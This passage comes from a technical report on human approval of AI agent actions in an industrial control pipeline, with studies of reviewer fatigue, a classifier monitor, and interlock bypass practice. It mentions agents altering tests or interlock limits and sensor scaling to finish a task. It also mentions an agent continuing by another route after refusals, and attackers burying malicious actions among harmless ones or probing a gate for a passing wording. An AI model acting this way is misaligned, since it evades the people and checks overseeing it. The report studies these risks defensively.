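In the third group, people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 excess actions that went ahead, participants approved 133, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15. Before the day began, participants had also said what they wanted the assistant to do in various situations. The assistant later asked permission 56 times for actions they had said it should never take, and they approved 24 of these requests. In those 24 cases, they had understood the action well enough to object to it in advance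 but did not refuse it when asked.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control. An engineer's confidence in her own oversight is therefore poor evidence that it works.

Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, which probably made people more willing to approve actions. Some of the excess actions were also mild. In the first group, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and without that action the group's block rate would have been about 68%. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the third group's block rate was still significantly lower than the first group's, but its difference from the second group's was no longer significant. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment ended, though the original sample gave a similar result.

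### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the largest test of the whole process, from noticing a dangerous action to stopping it. Through a research company, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to work with its programming agent in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the request did not run the dangerous command, because only the displayed text had changed.

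The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the language model that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic also published the overlap. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

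| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier let 116 commands through, and testers stopped six of those. Together, the two checks would have missed 110 commands, or 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone. Testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 if their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's. People and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, which reduced the benefit of using both.

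The 10.4% figure is an estimate, because Anthropic never ran the two checks in sequence. A tester who saw only the requests that passed the classifier would have had fewer to read and might have read them more carefully, or she might have trusted the classifier and been less careful.

Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test, and it published the result when announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. The published results don't include how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. In Ji and colleagues' stress test, where the hard part was working out what the user had permitted, auto mode missed 81% of unauthorised actions.

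The choice of commands is less of a problem for the human result, because commands that were harder to recognise would probably have lowered the testers' score further.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, using a language model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, though, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

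People blocked more than half of the excess actions in Yan's first group but under a seventh of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 requests, more than a third of them for excess actions. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but an engineer who approves routine changes all day is in a situation much more like that of Anthropic's testers.

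### Automation bias before AI agents

In 1983, the human-factors researcher Lisanne Bainbridge called this problem an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails (as summarised in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). On the tank line, an engineer who no longer writes controller programs may gradually become worse at finding mistakes in them.

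Later researchers named a more immediate effect, automation bias, in which people rely on an automated cue instead of looking at the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the automation did not report it, as when an operator overlooks a rising tank level because no alarm has sounded. In a commission error, someone follows a wrong recommendation, as when an engineer approves a setpoint because the agent proposed it.

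Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes on aviation, argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they already have. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention.

An experiment with 27 radiologists shows how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

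| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers invented the suggestions, and real products may be wrong less often than 12 times in 40. A lower error rate could make the bias worse, because a reviewer who rarely sees a mistake has less reason to look for one. Reviewers will trust an agent far more after 200 good changes than after ten correct suggestions.

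More recent experiments have tested whether explaining the automation helps. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid that was sometimes wrong advised participants to manoeuvre left or right. They followed correct advice 75.3% of the time and wrong advice 56.6% of the time, so they detected some of the errors. Participants who also saw a display meant to make the aid more transparent followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who did not see it. The difference was not statistically significant, and there was no sign that the display helped.

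A permission request differs from advice in that the agent asks a question instead of recommending an answer. But the engineer knows when she reads the request that the agent has already decided the action is right.

### When more requests make approval less safe

If attention runs out, every unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, put this into a model, published in June. A guard gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. The person's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, depends on how many requests ℓ she has already reviewed:

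r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can review before she tires. If C is 25, she catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request. Her catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. With a high threshold, the guard lets too many dangerous actions through without review, while a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that she is soon too tired to stop the dangerous ones. For a capacity of 25, the best setting sent her 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous actions still took effect. When she was sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones took effect.

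An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the model, when the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, such an attack had a 40% chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the chance stayed at zero until about 100 harmless actions.

No human reviewers took part in Turan's study. He simulated reviewer fatigue, and his finding that safety falls when the guard asks for review too often follows from the formula he assumed. He used three language-model personas to estimate how much reviewers disagree about risk. The "pragmatic" persona labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, while the "cautious" one labelled 45 safe. Turan acknowledges these limits and calls for a study with people.

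Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands at the start of a session and about 5% by the end. This gives some support to the decline Turan describes, but it contradicts the assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Reducing the number of requests would keep an engineer from getting worse, but she might still miss many dangerous commands.

### Fewer requests and review of plans

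Constant permission requests also drive people to switch them off, which removes a chance to catch dangerous actions. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions in its programming agent begin with permission checks disabled, and that 62% of users have at some point either disabled them or told the software to stop asking about shell commands.

But Yan's results show that cutting the number of requests isn't enough. The group with its own rules answered about 11 requests instead of 18 and blocked fewer excess actions. Eighteen requests in two minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is probably weak evidence of what happens after the first hundred.

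Which cases reach a person also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. People had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's to bring both to 76% reliability. The second system was presumably better at identifying cases that needed review. On the tank line, automatic limits and staged copies would leave the engineer with a few decisions about loading programs.

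A system can also ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users refuse 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans. A plan states an intention, such as "raise the interlock limit so that the foam test passes", which an engineer can object to more easily than a changed number in a file. The engineer also sees the plan before any work has started, so refusing it wastes little effort.

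Many refusals probably come from users who wanted a different design or had forgotten to mention something, so the 39% isn't the share of dangerous plans that people catch. Most single requests are also harmless, so a low refusal rate is partly to be expected from careful readers.

A sensible plan can also make a bad step harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by citing the agent's "reasonable" process. The researchers tested three summaries, and people found the fewest errors with the flowchart, which focused most on the process. An engineer who approves a plan therefore still needs a gate that checks each step against it and a separate approval for the finished program.

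When an engineer refuses a request, the pipeline should record what she refused. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected his refusals. The engineer on the tank line should be able to choose between "not this edit" and "no change to the interlock by any means". If she chooses the second, a gate should block any later attempt by the agent to change the interlock.

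### Showing effects instead of commands

If people can't infer an action's effect from its text, the software can run the action in an isolated copy of the project and show them the result. *Shall We Approve?* tests this with a language model as the approver. The software lists the files a command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. On tasks where a harmless-looking tool would destroy a protected file, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with this list and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. The approver blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless.

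The test does not show that a tired person would read the list. The closest evidence about people is Wu and colleagues' survey of developers. For four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, developers who inspected the differences between old and new code gave approval without close review less often. Perhaps seeing the differences gives people something definite to check, but careful developers may also be more likely to look at them.

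A better display can also increase confidence without improving decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people using it found errors faster, but their final accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Still, a plant that adopts a new approval screen should measure whether engineers refuse more bad changes with it, rather than rely on their opinion of the screen.

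### Planted errors as a measure of attention

Anthropic and Dissanayake and colleagues both measured attention by inserting errors and counting how many of them people caught. A plant could do the same during normal work. The pipeline would occasionally send the engineer a change with a known fault, such as an interlock limit of 1,000 litres, and record her decision. It would discard the change whatever she decided, then tell her it was a test. The deployment tool would also need a list of these faulty versions so that it could refuse to load them if the pipeline failed to discard one.

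The planted faults should come from the hazard analysis, so that they resemble the mistakes that matter. The pipeline must also record how often the engineer refuses good changes, because an engineer who refuses everything will catch every planted fault without telling good changes from bad ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real signs of trouble from harmless ones.

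Measuring how reliably a reviewer catches errors takes a long time. If she catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her measured rate is 70%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. If she handles 20 requests a day and one in 50 is planted, even those 20 trials take 50 working days. The pipeline could plant errors more often, but bad changes would then be more common than in real work, and she might become more alert than usual.

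Planted errors may also improve attention for a short time. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious test failure, and only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of a warning fades quickly. Participants fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first half of the session and 51.4% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, although practice may account for some of the gain.

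Mitchell and colleagues suggest other ways to maintain attention, including deliberate pauses, rotation between reviewers and training in recognising fatigue. They base these suggestions on earlier research and do not test them. A plant could test such measures on its own staff with planted errors, for instance by comparing the share of errors they catch before and after it limits each engineer to 30 approvals per shift.

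The catch rate also affects whether an approval point is worth its cost. The earlier calculation for the tank line assumed that the engineer catches half of the errors, which made an approval point worthwhile if the average error costs more than €4,000. With the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about €14,700. With their 5% rate late in a session, it rises to €40,000.

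## Suspending and changing safety constraints

Sometimes a person has to overrule a safety constraint rather than overrule the automation. Suppose a float switch cuts the pump's power when the tank is nearly full. If the float sticks in its raised position, the pump won't start even when the tank is empty. The staff must then either stop the line or suspend the shut-off until a technician replaces the float. This deliberate, temporary suspension is a bypass, though plant staff also call it an inhibit or, confusingly, an override.

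A faulty sensor is one of several reasons to bypass a safety constraint. Technicians may need to test a shut-off without stopping production. Some limits can't be met during start-up. For example, a switch that stops a pump when its outlet pressure is too low would block every start, because the pressure builds up only once the pump is running. A constraint can also prevent the right response to an unforeseen emergency. If an interlock keeps a tank's outlet shut until the laboratory has cleared the product, operators can't drain the tank when it cracks.

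### How process plants manage a bypass

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems, which are the sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to its safe state. Schneider Electric, which makes controllers for these systems, quotes the standard's clauses on bypasses. A plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. Operators must also know what to do before and during the bypass, what to do before removing it, and how long it may last.

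For US offshore oil and gas platforms, eCFR's *General platform operations* lets staff take a safety device out of service only for start-up, maintenance or testing, and only the minimum number of devices at once. Staff must flag each device and monitor its function until it is back in service. On a platform with computer-based safety controls, someone must sit at a station that displays the relevant conditions and the active bypasses, and must be able to shut down production from there despite the bypass.

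Practice can be much looser. BSEE (2025), the US offshore regulator, inspected five platforms with different operators and found that staff at several did not log their bypasses properly. One operator allowed some bypasses to last 12 hours after only a conversation between the control room and the installation manager. Operators also bypassed more than they needed to. A single pressure transmitter often triggers both a high-pressure and a low-pressure shutdown, and only the low-pressure one interferes with start-up. The popular "maintenance bypass" disabled both, which removed the protection against overpressure just as the pressure was rising. Five platforms are too few to show how common these practices are.

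BSEE recommends that each log entry identify the bypassed device, the reason, and when the bypass began and ended. The best improvement may be to reduce the need for bypasses. *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass*, from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, advises designers to choose safeguards that don't need suspending at start-up. Where that isn't possible, the control system can suspend the safeguard automatically and restore it after a set time.

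The restoration of a suspended protection needs to be checked, because a protection that someone forgot to restore looks the same as a working one. An explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005 followed a failure of this kind. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* explains that a petrol tank had a level gauge and an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling. Technicians tested the switch by moving a lever, and a padlock then had to hold the lever in its working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they didn't fit it. The switch was therefore inoperable when the gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. Petrol began to overflow at about 5:37, and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people.

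Nobody at Buncefield had decided to suspend the switch, so there was no bypass log or time limit. The British HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* tells operators of similar switches to return the lever to its correct position and lock it there after every test.

### A bypass on the tank line

Suppose the tank's float switch has started to stick, and juice waiting upstream will spoil if the line stops for two hours. A technician asks to bypass the switch while he replaces the float. The engineer responsible for the shut-off must first find out what the switch protects against. AIChE's *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* suggests checking why the device was installed and what its specification says. On this line, the float switch is the only protection against a faulty level sensor.

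The substitute protection therefore has to work without the sensor. The engineer limits each fill to 600 litres, has the technician throttle a hand valve to limit the flow to 2 litres a second, and posts an operator beside the tank to watch a gauge glass, a transparent tube that shows the level directly.

The earlier calculation set the limit at 950 litres. If the glass can be wrong by 10 litres, the operator has to keep the reading below 940. At 2 litres per second, a fill that fails to stop at 600 reaches 940 in (940 − 600) / 2 = 170 seconds. The controller and the valve take six seconds to respond, which leaves her 164 seconds to notice and press the stop button. With the usual 850-litre fill at full flow, she would have had three seconds.

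| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The technician requests a two-hour bypass of the float switch and gives the reason. |
| 9:15 | The engineer sets the conditions above and checks that the job can't wait until the tank is idle. |
| 9:30 | With the valve throttled and the operator in place, the engineer turns a key that bridges the float switch. A timer starts, and a lamp lights at the tank and in the control room. |
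| 9:30 to 10:50 | The technician replaces the float. The pipeline refuses to load any program or setpoint. |
| 10:50 | The engineer turns the key back. The technician lifts the new float by hand, and the operator confirms that the pump won't start. He lowers it, and she confirms that the pump will. |
| 11:00 | A second technician checks that the float moves freely. The engineer closes the log entry and only then lifts the limits on level and flow. |

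The key bridges only the float switch, so the stop button keeps working. Kenexis' *Bypass Safety Instrumented Functions* follows a similar principle, generally letting operators bypass a safety system's inputs but not its commands to valves and motors. If the work isn't finished by 11:30, the timer removes the bridge. With no float in place, the circuit is open, so the pump stops and the technician has to make a new request, which the engineer can assess afresh.

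### Break-glass access in software operations

Software teams have a similar arrangement called break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm. Normally, engineers can change the running system only through the pipeline. If the pipeline fails, or would take too long during an outage, the engineer on call can use an emergency account with much wider permissions.

| | Bypass in a plant | Break-glass access |
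|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The person responsible for the protection agrees beforehand | The engineer on call often decides alone, and colleagues review her decision afterwards |
| Time limit | The hazard analysis sets a maximum | The credentials expire automatically |
| Visible status | A lamp or screen shows the bypass | Opening the account alerts the team |
| Substitute protection | Lower limits, or a person watching | Often only a colleague watching, or nothing |
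| Logging | Device, reason, start and end | Every command |
| Restoration | Staff test the protection | The team replaces the credentials and puts the emergency changes through normal review |

Deciding first and reviewing later makes sense when the approvers are asleep or the approval software has also failed. The emergency account also has to work without the usual login system, because that system may be down during the outage.

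The main weakness of an emergency account is that it may suspend every gate at once, whereas a plant bypass suspends one device. On the tank line, the account could be allowed to stop the pipeline and reinstall an earlier approved program, but not to change the interlock's limit. The account's credentials must also be kept where the agent cannot access them, unlike the token at PocketOS.

### The Bayer CropScience explosion

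On 28 August 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. Two workers died, and authorities advised more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors. The US Chemical Safety Board's report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), attributes the accident partly to interlocks that staff had bypassed.

The vessel broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. Operators were supposed to partly fill it with clean solvent and heat the solvent to 135 °C before adding any methomyl, so that the methomyl would decompose as it arrived instead of accumulating. Two interlocks kept the feed valve shut, one until the solvent was hot enough and the other until it was circulating.

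More than one operator told investigators that the heater reached only about 130 °C. Some had therefore got used to bypassing the temperature interlock at start-up and opening the valve by hand when the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees too cool. The heat of the reaction then warmed it the rest of the way. When the CSB released its findings, it said managers had known about such bypasses. Supervisors also commonly stayed logged in with their passwords so that operators could suspend troublesome protections.

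In August 2008 the staff restarted the unit with a new vessel and an unfamiliar control system. Programmers had left the circulation interlock in bypass. Faulty valves upstream had upset the balance of solvents, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. The staff found no crystals and concluded that the unit wasn't producing methomyl. Laboratory results showed that it was, but the staff did not review them.

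At about 4 a.m. on the 28th, an operator opened the feed valve by hand, with the temperature interlock bypassed. The vessel was nearly empty and unheated. The night shift didn't tell the day shift that the feed was running, so nobody took the scheduled sample. When an operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 p.m., the temperature began to climb much as it would in a normal start-up. But a steam valve was closed, so the heater was supplying no heat. The heat came from the methomyl and another chemical decomposing.

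The high-pressure alarm sounded at about 10:25 p.m. The operator suspected a blocked vent, sent two colleagues to look and switched the vessel to full cooling. The vessel exploded at 10:33. Investigators estimated that it contained at least 40% methomyl, but the cooler could handle only about 0.5%.

Poor training, untested equipment and an incomplete start-up review also contributed, but the CSB describes the two interlocks as the most important layer of protection against too much methomyl. The 2005 hazard analysis had assumed that the interlocks would be active. Its team noted that operators could change the control program and alarm settings, but made no recommendation about access.

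Operators also bypassed the limit entirely, although they needed to start only about 5 to 10 degrees below it. A temporary limit of 125 °C, if the engineers had found it safe, would have allowed the usual start-up and still kept methomyl out of a cold vessel.

### When the limit is part of the data

BSEE found that one platform had been producing with its entire safety system in bypass. A project team had edited the ladder logic, a common form of controller program, to suspend groups of devices during construction work. Nobody reversed the edits when production resumed, and the staff didn't know the devices were out of service.

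The same thing can happen on the tank line, because the interlock's limit is a number in the files that the pipeline is meant to edit. An agent that raises the limit from 900 to 1,000 litres has suspended the protection without turning a key, lighting a lamp or starting a timer. The agent may only be trying to finish its task, like agents that alter a failing test to make it pass.

Locking a constraint's numerical limit isn't enough to protect the constraint. A tank with a locked limit of 900 litres can still overflow if an agent changes the sensor's scaling so that 1,000 litres reads as 900. The agent could also edit the rule that compares the reading with the limit, or the pipeline setting that determines whether the rule runs. Engineers therefore have to list everything the constraint depends on and protect all of it.

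Engineers usually start by keeping the limits, the sensor scaling and the gate's rules in a separate repository, which the agent can read but not change. The process engineer owns this repository, and the production team has to ask her for changes. This prevents accidental edits, but it fails if the agent finds a credential with wider access or can edit the list of owners.

Digital signatures protect the files even if someone gets write access to them. The process engineer signs each approved version with a secret key, and the controller or deployment tool checks the signature with the matching public key. A hash alone is weaker, because anyone who can replace both the file and its recorded hash can make them match. The pipeline must not be able to access the secret key or replace the public key. The tool should also refuse older versions, because their signatures are still valid. A valid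 signature doesn't show that a limit is correct, so if the engineer signs a limit of 1,000 litres by mistake, the file will still pass the check.

A second reviewer can catch some of those mistakes. If two reviewers each independently miss half of the bad changes, a quarter get past both. Reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so the true share is probably higher. The reviewers must be two people other than the author. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then approves it has reviewed her own request, and a second agent running on the same model may miss the same mistakes as the first. This extra review is practical because limits should change rarely. Plants could also require it only for changes that weaken protection. For example, anyone might lower the tank's interlock limit, but raising it would take two signatures.

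The last defence is a check that the pipeline has no authority to alter. The gate should at least run from the approved version of its rules, because a proposed change could otherwise disable it. A separate monitor can read the limit from the running controller and raise an alarm if it differs from the signed limit. The float switch is more independent, because no file sets its height. The offshore rules in eCFR require similar independence in new installations by prohibiting a control device and a safety device from sharing a sensing point.

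### The Triton intrusion

A separate safety controller is independent of the ordinary control system only if changes to it take a separate route. In 2017, attackers used malware now known as Triton to break into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers were meant to shut the plant down if the ordinary control system let it become dangerous. The attackers reached an engineering workstation that could program the controllers and tried to install their own code.

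The attempt to reprogram the safety controllers caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down, which led investigators to the intrusion. If the attempt had succeeded, the plant could have kept running normally with no working protection until an accident or another attack made that protection necessary. The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent reprogramming, but it was reportedly set to allow it.

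The tank line would have the same weakness if the agent's deployment tool could also load programs onto a safety controller. A mistaken agent, or someone using a stolen credential, could then remove both the normal stop and its backup. The safety controller needs its own credential and workstation, and staff need to return its key to the "run" position after each authorised change.

### Constraints with and without exceptions

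Some engineers would respond to such cases by forbidding any bypass of the most important constraints. Every exception needs a mechanism, which an attacker, a hurried supervisor or an agent can misuse. Exceptions also become routine. The start-up bypass at Bayer had worked before, so operators had little reason to expect that it would be fatal on a night when the vessel was cold and nearly empty. A rule without exceptions also means that a tired person does not have to judge whether a case is special.

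The opposing view is that nobody can foresee every situation, so a rule without exceptions will eventually do harm. For example, the interlock on the tank's outlet would keep product in a cracked tank. People also evade rules that stop them from working. If the plant provides no official way to bypass a stuck float, someone may connect a wire across it, creating a bypass with no lamp, timer or log entry. Accident reports can't settle the dispute, because investigators study the bypasses that ended badly and rarely the ones that prevented harm.

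Forbidding all exceptions to a rule works best where obeying it always leaves a safe course of action. "The agent may never change an interlock limit" is a good candidate because an engineer can still make the change, so obeying the rule causes a delay at worst. The agent also shouldn't be able to bypass a protection, switch off the log or delete the last restorable backup, whatever reason it gives. If the agent could get an exception by claiming an emergency, an attacker could plant an instruction containing the same claim.

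Exceptions are easier to justify when a constraint depends on a sensor that can fail, or when two safety rules can conflict. The outlet interlock needs a bypass for leaks, and the float switch needs one for repairs. Whether to allow an exception also depends on who is asking, since a rule can be absolute for the agent while an authorised engineer can still suspend it.

The offshore rules combine the two approaches. For start-up, staff can bypass ordinary devices on their own authority, but they need approval from the regulator, which has no production target to meet, before bypassing emergency shutdown, fire detection or gas detection. If they bypass parts of the emergency shutdown system for maintenance, they must provide equivalent protection.

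That requirement separates the forbidden state from the device that prevents it. While the float switch on the tank line is bypassed, an overflow is still forbidden. The engineer may grant the bypass only because the lower fill, the throttled valve and the operator prevent an overflow without the switch. If she can't find an adequate substitute, the line has to stop.

A bypass that staff request at every start-up points to a fault in the equipment or the constraint. At Bayer, the engineers could have repaired the heater, or tested whether 130 °C was hot enough and, if so, changed the limit through a proper review.

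## Testing constraints and overrides for reliability

A protection can also stop working without anyone touching it, and unlike a bypass, this failure leaves no log entry. If the contacts of the tank line's float switch weld together, the pump still starts and stops normally, and nobody finds out until the level sensor fails and the tank overflows. A broken pump stops production within minutes, but a float switch does nothing in normal operation, whether or not it works.

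Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure because the switch won't work when needed and no automatic self-check reports the fault. A float stuck in the raised position is a safe failure because it keeps the pump off and someone soon comes to repair it. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden failure keeps growing until someone finds and repairs it.

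Staff look for these failures with a proof test, which *Proof testing* (Green, 2016) defines as a periodic test to detect dangerous hidden failures in a safety-related system. On the tank line, a technician could disable the normal stop and fill the tank with water to the level where the float should cut the power. Lifting the float by hand is quicker, but it wouldn't reveal a float that has soaked up juice and no longer rises.

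### Failure probabilities and integrity levels

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a protective function fails when needed. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, uses PFD to define four safety integrity levels (SILs). The first two ranges below come from the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), and the third comes from Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026).

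| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The PFD applies to functions that a plant needs less than once a year on average, such as the float switch. For functions used more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. A gate that checks requests all day would fall under the hourly limit.

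The average PFD of a single switch depends on how often it fails and how often staff test it. Suppose dangerous undetected failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and technicians test the switch every T hours and repair any fault at once. The chance that it has failed by t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is

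PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the switch fails dangerously about once in 114 years. Testing it yearly (T = 8,760 hours) gives a PFD of 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. Testing the same switch every four years gives 0.0175, which is in the SIL 1 range. If the normal stop failed once a year, the tank would overflow about once in 228 years with yearly tests and once in 57 years with four-yearly tests.

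Lundteigen describes how plants keep this calculation up to date. They record the failures they find, recalculate the failure rate and test more often if the PFD has risen above its limit. More frequent tests don't make the switch more reliable, so a plant may eventually have to replace a poorly designed one.

The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. HSE says a test may miss some because certain parts can't be tested without destroying them, and certain tests would require stopping the process or exposing workers to danger. In the 61508 Association's example of a valve test, staff time the valve's movement and inspect it but don't check for internal leaks, so they miss 15% of its failures.

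If a test finds a share c of the faults, the rest remain until someone replaces the switch after T₂ hours:

PFD ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λT₂/2

With 85% coverage, yearly tests and a replacement every ten years, the float switch has a PFD of 0.0037 + 0.0066 = 0.0103, just outside SIL 2. The 15% of faults that the test misses contribute more than the 85% it finds, because the missed faults remain until the switch is replaced.

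### Two switches and their common causes

The plant could fit a second float switch so that either one can cut the pump's power. If the two failed independently, the chance that both had failed by time t would be (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over a test interval T. With yearly tests, that average would be 0.000026, in the SIL 4 range.

But both floats hang in the same juice, and the same technician may install them wrongly on the same afternoon. Reliability engineers call such shared failures common-cause failures, and use β for their share of all dangerous failures. With β = 10%, the calculation becomes

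PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 = 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

Common causes account for about 95% of the result. The second switch improves the PFD by a factor of 9.5 instead of 171, and a third identical switch would add almost nothing. A level detector from a different manufacturer that works on a different principle would help more because it would share fewer causes of failure.

The same pattern appears in the 61508 Association's example, a shut-off system with three pressure transmitters and two valves. If yearly tests find every fault, the system has a PFD of 0.0013, of which the pair of valves contributes 0.00105. According to the published failure rates, about 90% of the valves' share comes from common causes. In a later version of the calculation, allowing for tests that miss some faults raises the PFD from 0.0014 to 0.0034.

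A shared controller is another source of common-cause failure. *Guidelines on Safety Instrumented Systems in Major Hazards Installations* (2020), from Singapore's Ministry of Manpower, generally lets plants claim that an ordinary control system reduces risk by a factor of at most 10. Plants can claim more only if the system meets the stricter requirements for safety systems. The tank line's interlock runs on the same PLC as the normal stop, so an analyst should assume it fails at least one time in ten.

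### Why these formulas do not fit software gates

A float switch wears out at an unpredictable moment, and λ is the rate at which this happens. Software does not wear out. Its faults are systematic, meaning that someone built them in and they cause a failure whenever the conditions that trigger them occur. If the tank line's gate misreads a setpoint written as "8.5e2", it has done so since its release and will do so every time, so averaging over the time since the last test is meaningless for such a fault.

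Running two identical copies of the gate doesn't protect against a systematic fault, because both copies misread the same setpoint. For such a fault, β (the fraction of failures shared by both copies) is 100%. Two gates written by different programmers may still share a fault if both programmers worked from the same mistaken specification.

A miss rate measured on typical requests also does not apply when an agent or an attacker chooses the inputs. A float switch responds to whatever level the tank reaches, but an agent chooses what to submit to the gate and may try another version after each refusal. An attacker can search for the one wording in a thousand that gets through and then use it every time.

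When engineers replace a worn switch with an identical one, what they know about its failure rate still applies. A new version of a language model is a different component, even if the provider keeps its name, and may make different mistakes. Editing the judge's instructions or giving the agent a new tool may also change the mistakes they make.

According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. She explains that AI makes it hard to achieve properties the standard requires, including a correct specification and predictable behaviour. Training data specify a model only indirectly, and engineers can't review its workings as they would ordinary code. A 2024 document from the international standards bodies, ISO/IEC TR 5469, outlines possible ways to use AI in safety functions, and work on a formal standard has begun. Until that standard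 is published, the tank line's engineers should claim no integrity level for a gate based on a language model, although the gate may still prevent many mistakes.

### The limit on what successful trials can prove

Without a failure rate, engineers can count how often a gate fails in trials. Suppose it blocks all of n violations, and its true miss rate is p. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

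(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

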